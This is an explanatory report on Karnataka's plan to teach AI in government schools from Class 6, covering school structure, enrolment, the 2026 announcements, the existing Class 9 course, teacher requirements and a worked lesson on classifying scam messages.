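# Karnataka's plan to teach artificial intelligence in government schools from Class 6

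## How Karnataka's government schools work and what AI education can mean

Karnataka is a state in southern India whose capital, Bengaluru, is the centre of the country's software industry. On 5 October 2026 its Chief Minister, D K Shivakumar, told officials to look for ways to bring artificial intelligence (AI) training to government schools from Class 6, the sixth year of school, when children are about eleven. Deccan Chronicle (2026) reported in *Karnataka Plans to Introduce AI Training in Govt Schools From Class 6* that such training had already begun in Class 9, where pupils are about fourteen. The state runs and pays for government schools, unlike private schools and the privately managed "aided" schools that receive public money.

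Shivakumar succeeded Siddaramaiah, also of the Congress party, in June 2026. Public TV (2026) reported on 1 June that Shivakumar would be sworn in on 3 June. Some of the programmes that are relevant to the Class 6 plan therefore come from Siddaramaiah's government, particularly from the budget he presented in March 2026.

### Where Class 6 and Class 9 sit

Indian officials use two sets of names for the stages of school. In a December 2025 answer to India's Parliament about Karnataka, the national education ministry used the older names, which are primary for Classes 1 to 5, upper primary for Classes 6 to 8, and then secondary. The National Education Policy of 2020 introduced new names, which Careers360's *UDISE+ 2024-25* lists beside the old structure. Both systems start a new stage at Class 9.

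| Classes | Usual age | Older name | Name in the 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6–10 | Primary (in Karnataka, lower primary) | Foundational to Class 2, then preparatory |
| 6–8 | 11–13 | Upper primary (in Karnataka, also higher primary) | Middle |
| 9–10 | 14–15 | Secondary, or high school | Secondary |
| 11–12 | 16–17 | Higher secondary (in Karnataka, pre-university) | Secondary |

Class 6 counts as primary education in Karnataka. A Class 6 child in the government system typically attends a higher primary school, and a Class 9 child attends a high school. India's public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), treated lower and upper primary together when it examined the state's primary schools.

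Some high schools do have Class 6 pupils. In UDISE+, the education ministry's annual school census, a "secondary" school may run from Class 1 to 10, from 6 to 10, or only from 9 to 10. Karnataka is also creating more schools that span these classes, called Karnataka Public Schools, which put everything from the early grades to pre-university on one campus. The March 2026 budget promised to upgrade 800 schools to this model over three years for about Rs 3,900 crore (a crore is ten million), according to Shivani (2026), in *Karnataka Education Budget 2026-27*. The work was still going on in December, when Shilpa (2026) reported in the Kannada-language newspaper *Kannada Prabha* on plans to upgrade 122 schools in ten mining-affected sub-districts. But 800 schools are under 2 per cent of the government total, and for most Class 6 children the nearest AI course is at a different school.

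Extending a high-school course down three years to Class 6 therefore means teaching it in different buildings, which may lack the equipment. About half of Karnataka's schools of all kinds, 37,939 out of 74,859, had a working computer for teaching in 2024–25, and about the same number had an internet connection. Nationally, 58 per cent of schools had working computers for teaching and 63.5 per cent had internet.

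The teachers are also different, because for Class 9 the state's education department is recruiting guest teachers, temporary staff who often fill vacant permanent posts, and sending them to high schools. The average Karnataka school has six teachers and 157 pupils. More than a quarter of schools have thirty pupils or fewer, and 7,349 have only one teacher. Many of the smallest schools probably stop at Class 5 and so fall outside the plan, but a specialist AI teacher for each higher primary school would still be hard to justify. The state was already trying to fill 15,000 vacant teaching posts in schools and colleges when Siddaramaiah presented the March budget.

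The Class 9 course comes under the National Skills Qualifications Framework (NSQF), the national system of vocational levels. The Department of School Education & Literacy's *Spill Over Details Sheet* (2025) and its companion tables, which cover national funding for Karnataka, list the introduction of vocational education under secondary and higher secondary schooling. A higher primary school would therefore probably have to take time for AI from an existing subject or lengthen the school day.

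The same sheets list money for computers in schools that end at Class 8 separately from money for computers in schools that go further. They also suggest that equipment can arrive slowly. By 1 May 2025, officials had recorded the funds for 764 sets of digital hardware and software in elementary schools as fully spent, but only 15 of the sets as complete.

### How many schools and how many children

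Karnataka had 48,844 government schools with 4.73 million pupils in 2024–25, according to the Ministry of Education's *Declining Enrolment in Government Schools*, a February 2026 answer to Parliament. Private schools that take no state aid had 5.66 million of the state's 11.78 million pupils, Deccan Herald reported in *State sees small dip in school enrolment in 2024-25 academic yr*. A Class 6 programme confined to government schools would therefore miss more than half of the state's eleven-year-olds, unless private schools taught something similar.

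UDISE+ reports enrolment by stage rather than by class, so the number of Class 6 pupils has to be estimated. In 2024–25, 26.5 per cent of Karnataka's pupils were in Classes 6 to 8. That is about 31.2 lakh pupils, or roughly 10.4 lakh per class. Government schools teach 40 per cent of the state's pupils overall. If their share of Class 6 is the same, the plan concerns roughly 4.2 lakh children a year. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because the overall total includes pre-primary pupils, and most government schools either do not offer pre-primary classes or have only recently begun to.

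There is no equally good figure for the number of government schools with a Class 6. The charity Diya Foundation's *Karnataka has 41,589 govt primary schools and 4,871 govt high Schools* gives the split in its title, but the page is an undated fundraising appeal, so its figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, the Class 9 course, which covers 1,800 high schools, reaches a little over a third of government high schools, and primary schools outnumber high schools by more than eight to one. Not all primary schools reach Class 6. Among schools of every kind in the state, 22,515 end at Class 5 and 29,998 are in the upper primary category. Even so, the number of schools involved is likely to grow by much more than the number of year groups.

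Government schools are also losing pupils. Enrolment rose from 52.4 lakh in 2015–16 to 54.5 lakh in 2021–22, then fell by about 7 lakh, or 13 per cent, over the next three years. A separate count, which the exam-coaching site NammaKPSC summarised in *Decline in Enrolment in Karnataka State Board Schools* (2025), also shows a decline, with 38.2 lakh pupils in government schools in 2025–26. That total is not directly comparable with the earlier figures because it covers only state-board schools and lists those of the social welfare and minorities departments separately.

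According to The Week's *Enrolment in govt schools dropped by 17 lakh in 15 years* (2025), the state's school education minister attributed the long decline in enrolment to parents' preference for English-medium teaching, a growing interest in central syllabuses, migration and the spread of private schools. A government in that position would understandably want to offer AI lessons, whether or not they prove useful.

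A better argument for starting before Class 9 is that some children never reach it. Nationally, 88.3 per cent of pupils went on from the middle stage to the secondary stage, which begins in Class 9, according to figures for 2025–26 that the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) released in August 2026. A course that begins in Class 6 would reach many of the rest, though the share who don't go on in Karnataka's government schools could differ a good deal from the national average.

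### Who decides what

Karnataka's Department of School Education and Literacy has most of the power over a Class 6 course. It runs the government schools, launched the Class 9 course and is recruiting teachers for it, according to its statement in ummid.com's *‘AI, Python and …’: Karnataka Expands Digital Capabilities Across State Schools* (2026). (The national department of the same name issued the funding sheets above.) The state department and its agencies also decide what state-board schools teach.

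The Karnataka School Examination and Assessment Board (the state board) holds public examinations at the end of Class 10 and Class 12. A Class 6 pupil is more than four years away from the first. The department could start AI lessons in Class 6 without waiting for a board examination in the subject, which makes them easier to introduce. But schools may neglect the lessons, because they tend to protect teaching time for examined subjects.

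Shivakumar asked for support from the state's Information Technology department and private partners. The department can presumably offer technical staff, equipment and industry contacts, but it does not run schools. Neither it nor a company can add a subject to a government school's timetable unless the education department agrees.

The Union Ministry of Education writes national policy, funds schemes and pays for some schools of its own, according to the *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* by PRS, a research organisation that follows India's legislatures. In Karnataka, the ministry has sanctioned only 56 Kendriya Vidyalayas and 32 Jawahar Navodaya Vidyalayas, the two main types of these schools. It has much wider influence through its funding. Under Samagra Shiksha, the national scheme that supports state school systems, Karnataka asked for about Rs 2,249 crore for 2025–26 and the national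 department recommended about Rs 1,887 crore. The recommended amount included Rs 1,480 crore for elementary education, which covers Class 6, and Rs 361 crore for secondary.

Two other national bodies often appear in news about AI in schools. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) sets the syllabus for its affiliated schools, including the Kendriya and Navodaya Vidyalayas and many private schools. The National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) writes model curricula and textbooks, which states may adopt or adapt. A new CBSE curriculum, such as the one on AI and computational thinking for Classes 3 to 8, applies to Karnataka's state-board schools only if the state adopts it. Until then, children of the same age in CBSE schools and state-board government schools can have quite different entitlements to learn about AI.

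### Three things that go by the name of AI education

In August 2026, Shivakumar announced AI education from Class 6 as part of a package of AI and digital initiatives that also included a public AI university, according to webindia123's *Karnataka CM DK Shivakumar announces AI education from Class 6* (2026). Reporters have tended to cover the initiatives in such packages together. In the classroom, though, "AI education" can mean lessons about AI, lessons in coding, or AI software that teaches another subject. These need different teachers and have different results.

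Lessons about AI teach pupils how the systems work, how to use them and when not to trust them, which is often called AI literacy. The Class 9 course is mostly of this kind. One of its modules covers computer vision, the branch of AI that identifies what is in an image. In a lesson on it, pupils might label fifty photographs of mangoes and fifty of guavas, train a small program on them, and then test it on a green mango. If the program classifies it as a guava, the pupils can check their photographs and find that all the mangoes were yellow. This shows them that such a system depends on the examples it was trained on. Pupils could learn much the same thing from printed cards, without a computer.

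Coding is writing instructions for a computer. A pupil might write a few lines that print the seven times table, then change one number to print the eight times table. That program doesn't learn from data, and a child can become good at this kind of work without ever encountering AI. Some government schools already teach coding at this age. Murthy (2026), also in *Kannada Prabha*, described a higher primary school in Mysuru that offers it from Class 6. Coding is easily confused with AI lessons because the two overlap. The Class 9 AI course, for example, includes Python, a programming language commonly used to build AI systems. The people who write a Class 6 syllabus would have to decide whether eleven-year-olds need Python to understand AI.

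In the remaining case, pupils use an AI tutor, which is software that uses AI to teach another subject, such as reading or mathematics. They may learn nothing about AI itself. For example, if a girl keeps getting linear equations wrong because she loses the minus sign, the software detects the pattern and gives her easier problems to practise that step. If it works, she gets better at algebra. Siddaramaiah's March budget included a tutor of this kind, which the state was to develop with the Indian Institute of Technology in Dharwad for about 12.28 lakh students in Classes 8 to 12. The estimated cost was Rs 5 crore, or roughly Rs 41 a student, which would pay for few devices or teachers. The tutor is not meant for Class 6, and even if the state extended it, it would not count as AI training in the sense of the Class 9 course. The same budget also promised AI facial recognition to record attendance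 in schools, colleges and hostels, which involves no teaching.

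## What the Chief Minister announced and ordered in 2026

Shivakumar promised AI in schools before he took office. On 1 June 2026, the first day of Karnataka's school year, he told reporters that the state was entering an era of AI and that his government would give education a "new form", according to Public TV. He did not name a class or subject. He also does not seem to have inherited a plan for younger children from Siddaramaiah, whose March budget offered an AI tutor only from Class 8 upwards, as Lokmat Times reported it. The idea of starting in Class 6 appeared about six weeks after Shivakumar's June remarks.

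### July and August: from a Google conference to Independence Day

On 14 July Shivakumar opened Google I/O Connect India, a technology conference in Bengaluru. His main announcement was a state-led AI university. He also invited Google to work with Karnataka in five areas. ThePrint's *Karnataka CM Shivakumar announces India’s first govt-driven AI University* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, lists wider AI learning for the state's students among them, but doesn't mention Class 6. Upadhyaya (2026) reported in *Kannada Prabha* the next morning that the state would found the university and introduce AI lessons from Class 6. The lessons were probably a small part of the day, since the PTI report left them out.

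Ten days later, Shivakumar had breakfast with company heads ahead of the Bengaluru Tech Summit and again spoke of AI education from Class 6 onwards. The plan did not yet have any content. According to ANI's *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push* (2026), he told reporters that day that the government wanted a curriculum, and said "we will be planning for that".

Shivakumar made the formal announcement in his Independence Day speech on 15 August, launching the "AI Akshara Abhiyana and Coding Gurukula". *Akshara* means a letter of the alphabet, *abhiyana* a campaign, and *gurukula* a traditional school in which pupils live with their teacher. The Pioneer's *CM Shivkumar announces AI education programme for schools in Karnataka* describes a single programme under which all schools would introduce AI education from Class 6. A report from the news agency ANI, carried by webindia123,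 describes two initiatives and adds that the Coding Gurukula would offer free "special classes" in AI and coding to every student.

The difference could matter a good deal to a school. Teaching AI in the ordinary timetable needs a syllabus, a weekly period and a teacher in every school, while special classes could run after hours or in the holidays, at selected schools, for children who choose to attend. Either approach would fit the speech as the two outlets reported it.

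In the speech, the Chief Minister also promised that AI certificate courses would begin by January 2027 and that a committee on examination reform would report within two months. The state would turn 1,000 government schools into Karnataka Public Schools within two years, up from the 800 in three years promised in the March budget. Neither outlet gives a date, a cost or a number of teachers for the Class 6 lessons.

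### The October instruction

On 5 October, about four months after his government took office, Shivakumar reviewed the progress of its "100-day programmes", recruitment and other priority schemes. According to a statement from his office, which Deccan Chronicle carried in a PTI report, he told officials to "explore means" of introducing AI training in government schools from Class 6 and to "work toward extending" the existing Class 9 training. He also wanted them to look at Google's work in neighbouring Telangana, because the company had expressed interest in training pupils in Karnataka.

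Newspaper reports differed on how firm the plan was. The next morning, Hindustan Times (2026) ran the headline *CM: AI training in govt schools to start from Class 6*, but described Karnataka as "considering" the extension in its summary. Less than an hour and a half later, it published another version with "plans to introduce" in the headline. In the earlier headline, "to start from Class 6" could mean that lessons were about to begin, or only that Class 6 would be the lowest class to have them.

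It is about right to say that Karnataka "plans to introduce" the lessons. The statement from the Chief Minister's office does not suggest that they were about to begin, since officials still had to explore how to provide them and the only training it describes as under way is in Class 9. "Considering" is a little too weak, because Shivakumar had already promised the lessons in public and had now told his officials to work on them.

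The instruction was also narrower than the August promise. "All schools" would include private schools, even those that follow the CBSE syllabus, but in October Shivakumar mentioned only government schools. He may have retreated, or he may have started with the schools that the state runs. The reports don't make clear which, and he does not seem to have withdrawn the wider promise.

### December: Class 3 instead of Class 6?

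The education department's next public statement on AI lessons, in November, was about recruiting guest teachers for Class 9. The version reproduced in *‘AI, Python and …’: Karnataka Expands Digital Capabilities Across State Schools* contains nothing about Class 6.

Manjula (2026), in *3ನೇ ತರಗತಿಯಿಂದಲೇ AI ಶಿಕ್ಷಣ* ("AI education from Class 3 itself"), reported on 7 December that the school education minister, Madhu Bangarappa, now intended to bring AI into the government school curriculum from Class 3, when children are about eight, rather than from Class 6. He also promised computer education from the primary stage. His department had issued no official notification, and the form and scope of the lessons remained unclear.

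Bangarappa's version matters because he heads the department that would have to carry out the plan. The CBSE's new curriculum also begins in Class 3, which may be where the idea came from. Starting in Class 3 would make the plan much larger, adding three year groups and the schools that end at Class 5. It is not clear whether Bangarappa meant to replace the Chief Minister's plan, to add a simpler stage before it, or only to describe a long-term aim.

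### What the government has not decided

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a government order, a tender, a signed agreement with a company or a budget line for AI lessons in Class 6. The state's electronics and IT department has signed agreements with various companies, which Manjula cites as evidence of the government's general enthusiasm for AI, but these are not contracts to teach Class 6 students.

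Shivakumar wants the AI lessons, which he sees as an extension of the Class 9 training, and expects the IT department and private partners to help. The plan still lacks most of the details a head teacher would need.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starting class | Class 6 according to the Chief Minister, Class 3 according to the education minister |
| Schools | "All schools" in August, government schools in October |
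| Syllabus | None public; in July Shivakumar said that the government would plan one |
| Teaching hours | No figure, and no indication of which subject would give up time |
| Teachers | No announced recruitment for Class 6; the guest teachers are for Class 9 |
| Compulsory or optional | Unclear, partly because the August speech also offered "special classes" |
| Language of teaching | No decision specific to AI lessons |
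| Budget | No known allocation |
| Start date | None |

Several of these depend on one another. If the lessons are compulsory, every government school with a Class 6 needs someone who can teach them, and the state has to pay for that person's time or training. If they are optional, a few hundred schools with willing teachers could begin quickly, and the government could truthfully say that AI education had started in Class 6 even though most children were getting none. The syllabus also affects the cost, because a shortened version of the Class 9 course would need working computers, unlike lessons with printed cards.

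There is at least a general policy on language. Deccan Chronicle's *Will Offer LKG–Class 12 Education in Kannada, English* (2026) reported that Bangarappa promised in August to offer schooling in Kannada and English from lower kindergarten to Class 12. The Karnataka Public Schools are also to be bilingual. A Class 6 course would presumably follow the same policy, so somebody would have to write the material in both languages and find Kannada terms for ideas such as training data. Python's command words are in English even when the lesson is in Kannada.

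The August speech came eleven weeks into the school year and the October instruction four months into it, so the earliest realistic start is probably June 2027. The government could fund the lessons in the next budget if it comes in March, as the last one did. That would leave very little time to recruit or train teachers for thousands of schools, so a full start in 2027 looks unlikely unless preparations are further along than the public record suggests. A pilot in some schools would be easier.

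### The government's reasons

Shivakumar's most explicit argument is about rural children. "We want to take it to the rural children," he said of AI in July, and he asked companies to put their money into village schools rather than towns. Because of Bengaluru's technology industry, some city children can learn about AI from a parent, a neighbour or a private class, and a child in a distant village is less likely to have any of these. This is a reason to teach AI in rural schools, but not to start in Class 6. The government could serve rural children equally well by extending the existing Class 9 course to the high schools that still lack it. Relying on private partners could also make rural children harder to reach, since the partners may prefer schools that their staff can get to easily. Shivakumar's request to the companies suggests that he knows this.

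The case for parity with private schools is less direct. In August the government presented its AI and digital initiatives as a way to bridge the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without access to technology. Later that month Shivakumar launched KEO, a state-designed computer. webindia123's *KEO launch to take AI computing to every government school in Karnataka* (2026) reported that he wanted every government school pupil to have a chance to learn and build with new technologies. In these reports he did not compare them with private school pupils, but the comparison is easy to make because government schools have been losing children to private ones.

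Parity with private schools is a better reason for the October version of the plan, which covers only government schools, than for the August version, which covers every school in the state. If every school adds AI lessons, private schools with more computers and specialist teachers will probably teach them better, and the gap may persist or grow. A programme for government schools alone could narrow the gap, but only if it were good enough for parents to notice.

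The government also wants a larger pool of skilled workers. Shivakumar told the July conference that Karnataka accounted for nearly 40 per cent of India's software exports, and described the planned university as a source of AI talent. Business Today (2026) reported that talks with the AI company Anthropic in August covered certificates in AI, with the aim of creating one of India's largest groups of certified professionals. According to the Independence Day speech, the school programme was also meant to prepare students to compete globally.

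This reason suits a university or certificate course much better than Class 6. A child who enters Class 6 in June 2027 will finish Class 12 in 2034 and a three-year degree in 2037. Nobody can say which AI tools employers will use by then, and a course built around the tools of 2026 would be of little use to these students. The argument is stronger if the lessons make children curious about computing, or persuade some of them, such as girls in villages, that such work is open to them. Shivakumar did not discuss either benefit in his reported remarks.

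None of the reported statements explains why AI teaching should start in Class 6 rather than Class 5 or 8. The government has not published any evidence from the Class 9 course, which began only in the 2026–27 school year. Officials are therefore working on an extension before they can know whether pupils have learned much from that course.

### Reactions

Bangarappa's Class 3 proposal has drawn the sharpest public response so far. Manjula reports strong opposition from child psychiatrists, educationists and life-skills trainers, who see risks to children's independent thinking, privacy and emotional development. One critic objected that there is no research on the long-term effects of AI tools on eight-year-olds. The same critic worried about teaching children to use chatbots in Class 3, when they are still learning to work through a problem patiently.

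These objections apply only partly to Class 6. An eleven-year-old has had three more years of practice at working alone, although the lack of long-term evidence is a problem at that age too. Much also depends on what the lessons contain. The worry about impatience applies fully if students spend the lesson asking questions of a company's chatbot, but hardly at all to an exercise like the one with mangoes and guavas, which needs no chatbot. The government could answer much of the criticism by publishing a syllabus.

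Teachers have given their views on AI, but the public record does not yet include their views on this plan. The New Indian Express' *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026) reported a survey of government school teachers in September. The survey found general approval of AI but also gaps in training. Among the surveyed teachers who said that AI made them more effective, 86 per cent also feared that students could depend on it too much. The survey was about AI in education generally, and a teacher who likes using AI to prepare lessons may not want to teach a new subject about it.

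Business leaders have been more supportive. At the July meeting, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the biotechnology company Biocon, praised the state's approach and told ANI that the future lay in "educating our youth with AI" and creating jobs based on it. The government was courting her as a partner, and she was endorsing its whole AI strategy. She did not comment on the age at which lessons should begin.

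Teachers' unions and opposition parties do not appear to have taken a public position on teaching AI from Class 6. They may have no strong objection, or they may be waiting for details before objecting. A union would normally want to know who will teach the lessons and whether its members will have to add them to their current work. The government has not answered either question.

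## The AI course already offered in Class 9

The training that Shivakumar wants to extend is a vocational course in 1,800 government high schools. Parthiban (2025), in *Karnataka to complete recruitment of 11,000 teachers by next academic year*, reported the school education minister's count of 5,024 government high schools, so the course is meant for just over a third of them in 2026–27. The department has named six topics but does not seem to have published a syllabus, teaching hours, a marking scheme or an enrolment figure. The examples in the table come mostly from the CBSE's course in the same subject.

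| Topic | What a fourteen-year-old would meet |
|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | The difference between a program that follows rules written by a person and one that finds patterns in examples. Pupils also learn the steps of an AI project, from choosing a problem to testing the result. |
| Python | How to store a number under a name, repeat a step and make a choice. One exercise is a program that checks whether a person is old enough to vote. |
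| Data analytics | Collecting figures, tabulating them and drawing a graph. Pupils might count the vehicles that pass the school and find the busiest hour. |
| Computer vision | How software recognises what is in a picture. Pupils can play Quick, Draw!, a Google game in which software guesses what they are sketching. |
| Natural language processing | How software handles human language, for example by working out which words have related meanings. |
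| Generative AI | How software produces new text and images, and what can go wrong. Pupils might try to pick out the AI-made picture from a set of photographs. |

### Whether Karnataka uses the CBSE syllabus

The CBSE introduced AI in Class 9 in 2019–20, according to PIB. Its *List of Skill Subject for Class IX* for 2026–27 still includes AI as an optional subject (code 417). There is some evidence that Karnataka adopted this syllabus instead of writing its own. Jagran Josh's *Karnataka Launches AI Curriculum Covering Python & Generative AI* (2026) described a Class 9 syllabus that connects AI with statistics, probability, linear algebra and calculus. The CBSE lists the same four branches of mathematics in its Class 9 course. This is an unusual list for fourteen-year-olds, so the match is unlikely to be chance, though the reporter may have used the CBSE document to fill out a short announcement.

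There is also some evidence that Karnataka's course doesn't exactly match the CBSE's. Karnataka's department lists computer vision and natural language processing as modules, but neither has its own unit in the CBSE's Class 9 course, where pupils meet them mainly through games. The NSQF label doesn't show that the courses are the same, because Goa also has an NSQF-aligned AI course for Classes 9 and 10, with quite different contents. In SCERT Goa's *AI Solution Developer trainee* (2024), Class 10 pupils train a program to recognise handwritten digits and then build an app around it. Karnataka's course is probably based on the CBSE's course 417, perhaps with changes, but the department has not confirmed this.

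The CBSE course is still the best available guide to what such a course involves. CBSE's *Artificial Intelligence (Sub. Code 417) Class IX*, the 2025–26 syllabus, divides the year as shown below. The hours and marks are the same in the 2026–27 version, which the exam-preparation site AglaSem reproduces in *CBSE Class 9 Syllabus 2027 Artificial Intelligence*.

| Part of the course | Hours | Marks |
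|---|---|---|
| Employability skills, such as communication and basic computing | 50 | 10 |
| Introduction to AI, the project cycle and ethics | 55 | 10 |
| Data literacy | 50 | 10 |
| Mathematics for AI | 25 | 7 |
| Generative AI | 20 | 5 |
| Python | 10 | 38 |
| Oral examination | – | 5 |
| Project, field visit or portfolio | – | 15 |
| **Total** | **210** | **100** |

Python takes up less than 5 per cent of the hours but accounts for 38 per cent of the marks. Eight of those marks are for the unit itself, 15 are for a file of at least fifteen programs, and 15 are for a practical examination in which pupils write three more. The unit has only nine practical hours, which allows at most 36 minutes for each program in the file, even if pupils spend none of that time learning the language. Pupils with a computer at home can catch up there, but many government school pupils don't have one. If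 Karnataka has copied this marking scheme, pupils' marks may depend more on access to a computer than on understanding of AI.

The course takes 210 hours, or six a week over a 35-week year. Nearly a quarter of that time goes to employability units, which have nothing to do with AI. They are included because 417 is a vocational subject, and they would make little sense for an eleven-year-old. Without them the course is 160 hours long, which is still a lot.

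In October 2026, NCERT released a much shorter AI module for Classes 9 to 12. It takes 20 hours and, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-On Learning* (2026), assumes no prior knowledge of AI. It covers machine learning, deepfakes, misinformation and data privacy, and some exercises need neither computers nor the internet, according to Mehta's *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12* (2026). Karnataka could offer the module to high schools that don't have the longer course. The CBSE plans to make computing and AI compulsory in Classes 9 and 10, according to Careers360's *CBSE Plans*.

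### One lesson, worked through

Part of the CBSE course is about evaluation, or checking how often an AI system is right. Pupils learn the terms true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. A teacher could cover all four in one lesson on scam text messages, using invented numbers.

The class starts with ten messages. Pupils count the warning words, such as "prize", "urgent" and "blocked", in each message, and the teacher tells them which messages are scams. The five scams have 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6 warning words. The five genuine messages have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3.

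The classifier labels a message a scam if it has at least a certain number of warning words. To train it, the pupils try each number in turn and keep the one that gives the fewest mistakes on the ten examples.

| Call it a scam if it has | Genuine messages flagged | Scams missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more warning words | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 1 | 2 |
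| 4 or more | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 4 | 4 |

"Two or more" is the best rule, and it classifies nine of the ten messages correctly. Its one mistake is to flag a genuine message that contains three warning words, perhaps an urgent notice about an unpaid electricity bill.

The teacher then tests the rule on ten new messages. Four are scams, with 0, 2, 3 and 5 warning words, and six are genuine, with 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. The rule catches three scams (true positives) and misses the one with no warning words (a false negative). It correctly passes four genuine messages (true negatives) and wrongly flags the other two (false positives). It gets seven out of ten right, down from nine on the first ten messages, because the pupils chose the rule to fit those. AI systems also tend to do worse on new cases than on the examples they learned from, so developers test them on new cases.

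If the class changes the rule to "three or more", the rule still gets three of the new messages wrong, but now it flags only one genuine message and misses two scams. The pupils can't work out by arithmetic which kind of mistake is worse, so they have to decide for themselves. A grandmother who might send her savings to a stranger would probably prefer the first rule, and a shopkeeper waiting for orders might prefer the second.

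### What was running when

On 5 October the Chief Minister's office said that AI training "has already started" for Class 9, Deccan Chronicle reported. Six weeks later the education department announced that it had "launched" the course and "initiated the recruitment" of guest teachers to teach it. On 16 November the ummid.com article *‘AI, Python and …’* still described the courses in the future tense.

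The state had begun looking for teachers much earlier. Star of Mysore's *State to recruit Engineering graduates for Govt. Schools* (2026) reported on 1 July that the department had set the eligibility rules for computer science teachers and that the government wanted engineering graduates to teach computer science and AI. In August the state advertised permanent posts, including 500 for computer science teachers. Applications closed on 7 September, but no date had been set for the required examination when the advertisement appeared. It is very unlikely that any of those teachers were in classrooms by 5 October.

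Both official statements could still be true. Some high schools may have started with teachers they already had, and the department may have looked for specialists afterwards. Or the Chief Minister's office may have meant only that the course was officially offered that year. No list of schools with classes in progress seems to be public, so it isn't clear how many pupils had begun by October. It is fairly clear, though, that the course was not running as designed in all 1,800 schools by mid-November, because the department was still recruiting teachers for it.

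This leaves little time in the current school year. A guest teacher who started in early December would have perhaps 16 teaching weeks before the end of March, and would need to teach AI for 13 hours a week to cover 210 hours. Most schools will presumably give this year's pupils a much shorter course. These pupils' results will not be a fair test of the full course, so officials planning for Class 6 may have no useful evidence from Class 9 until 2028.

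### The teachers

The department has published the guest teachers' duties but apparently not their qualifications or pay. The teachers are to run practical lessons, keep attendance, assess pupils and oversee admissions to the programme. The admissions duty suggests that the course is optional, as it is in CBSE schools, and that not everyone in Class 9 takes it.

The CBSE leaves hiring to the states but suggests a minimum qualification for teaching the subject, such as a diploma or bachelor's degree in computer science or IT. It also asks for a year of relevant work experience and the ability to communicate in English and the local language. New teachers should have 20 days of induction training, then five days of training each year. These standards are reasonable, but 20 days is a lot of training to give someone whose job may end in the spring.

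Karnataka relies heavily on temporary teachers in every subject. In December 2025, about a quarter of teaching posts were vacant in both its government primary schools (45,590 of 178,935) and its high schools (12,134 of 44,144). Shukla (2026), in *Karnataka govt to appoint 51,000 guest teachers in primary, high schools*, reported that the state had approved 40,000 guest teachers for primary schools and 11,000 for high schools in 2026–27, the same as the year before. If the number of vacancies has not changed much, these teachers would fill about nine in ten of them.

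The guest teachers' appointments last until a permanent teacher arrives or the school year ends. Star of Mysore's *51,000 Guest Teachers to be appointed* reports that the department was still asking officials for a proposal for funding their wages when it issued the notification. These teachers fill existing vacancies, mostly in ordinary subjects. AI is extra work, so schools will probably need teachers for it in addition to the 51,000.

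Permanent recruitment will help only a little. The state advertised 15,000 posts in August, of which 8,500 are for graduate primary teachers and 500 are for computer science teachers (Vishnukumar, 2026, *Karnataka Teacher Recruitment 2026*). Even if the state sent all 500 computer science teachers to schools with the AI course, there would be one for every three or four of those schools.

### How many teachers Class 6 would need

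Karnataka has 41,088 government primary schools, but many stop at Class 5. Among schools of all kinds in the state, about 57 per cent of those in the two primary categories go further. If the same is true of government schools, around 23,500 of them have a Class 6, with about 18 children each on average. This estimate assumes that each school has one Class 6 group and that a full-time specialist can teach 840 hours a year, or 24 hours a week for 35 weeks.

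The number of specialists then depends on the length of the course. One assumption is that Class 6 gets a course as long as the CBSE's in Class 9, and the other is that it gets a 15-hour module. CBSE schools could already offer a module of that length from Class 6 in 2025, according to The Week's *Centre to introduce AI in school curriculum from Class 3 onwards* (2025).

| | 210-hour course | 15-hour module |
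|---|---|---|
| Teaching hours a year across the state | 4.9 million | 350,000 |
| Schools that one specialist could serve | 4 | 56 |
| Full-time specialists needed | about 5,900 | about 420 |

The long course would need nearly twelve times as many specialists as the number of computer science teachers the state is now recruiting. In practice it would need even more, because the calculation allows no time for travel between four schools. Karnataka couldn't staff the course by June 2027, and probably not for years afterwards.

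The short module would need only 420 specialists, but each would have to visit 56 schools, many of them in remote villages, and few people could do that job. Having a teacher already at each school give the lessons would be more practical. The state would then have to hire almost nobody, but it would need to train about 23,500 people, many of whom have never studied computing. At five days each, that is 117,500 days of training, and small schools would struggle to cover the absences.

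These figures are for one year group. Teaching AI without a gap from Class 6 up to the Class 9 course means teaching it in Classes 7 and 8 too, which roughly triples the teaching hours. High schools may also need more staff, because the CBSE subject has a second year, set out in CBSE's *Artificial Intelligence (Sub. Code 417) Class X*. If Karnataka follows that pattern, its first AI pupils will reach Class 10 in June 2027. That is also the earliest realistic date for Class 6 to begin, so both year groups would need the same few specialists at the same time.

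### What would have to change for eleven-year-olds

The mathematics is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Pupils work on number patterns, simple statistics and the probability of everyday events, and the CBSE syllabus includes calculus and linear algebra only as examples of the mathematics that AI uses. Eleven-year-olds can count, fill in a table and read a bar chart, and they could do the whole scam-message lesson if the teacher said "seven out of ten" instead of "70 per cent".

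The programming exercises are harder to move down to Class 6, partly because of their mathematics. CBSE pupils write programs to work out simple interest, the discount on a price, and the surface area and volume of a cuboid. Schools usually teach most of this after Class 6. A child who doesn't know what simple interest is can copy the program from the board and get the right answer without learning anything about interest or programming. These exercises would need to be replaced with ones that use Class 6 arithmetic.

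Typing code is a difficulty in itself. This short Python program applies the rule from the lesson to three messages:

```python
for count in [2, 0, 3]:
    if count >= 2:
        print("scam")
```

The idea is easy enough for an eleven-year-old, but the program stops working if the child forgets either colon, leaves out a quotation mark or fails to indent the second line. It also needs square brackets and a "greater than or equal to" sign, which take a beginner some time to find on a keyboard. With two or three children at each computer and lessons of 40 minutes or so, a class could spend most of its time looking for missing punctuation.

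The CBSE's list of suggested projects includes tools that don't require pupils to type code. With Teachable Machine, a free Google website, pupils train a classifier by showing it pictures and never see any code. With Machine Learning for Kids, they can train a model and then use it in Scratch, a language in which children build programs by snapping coloured blocks together. A Class 6 course could rely on tools like these and leave typed Python until Class 9. Some children would be ready for Python sooner, and schools with a capable teacher could offer it as an extra.

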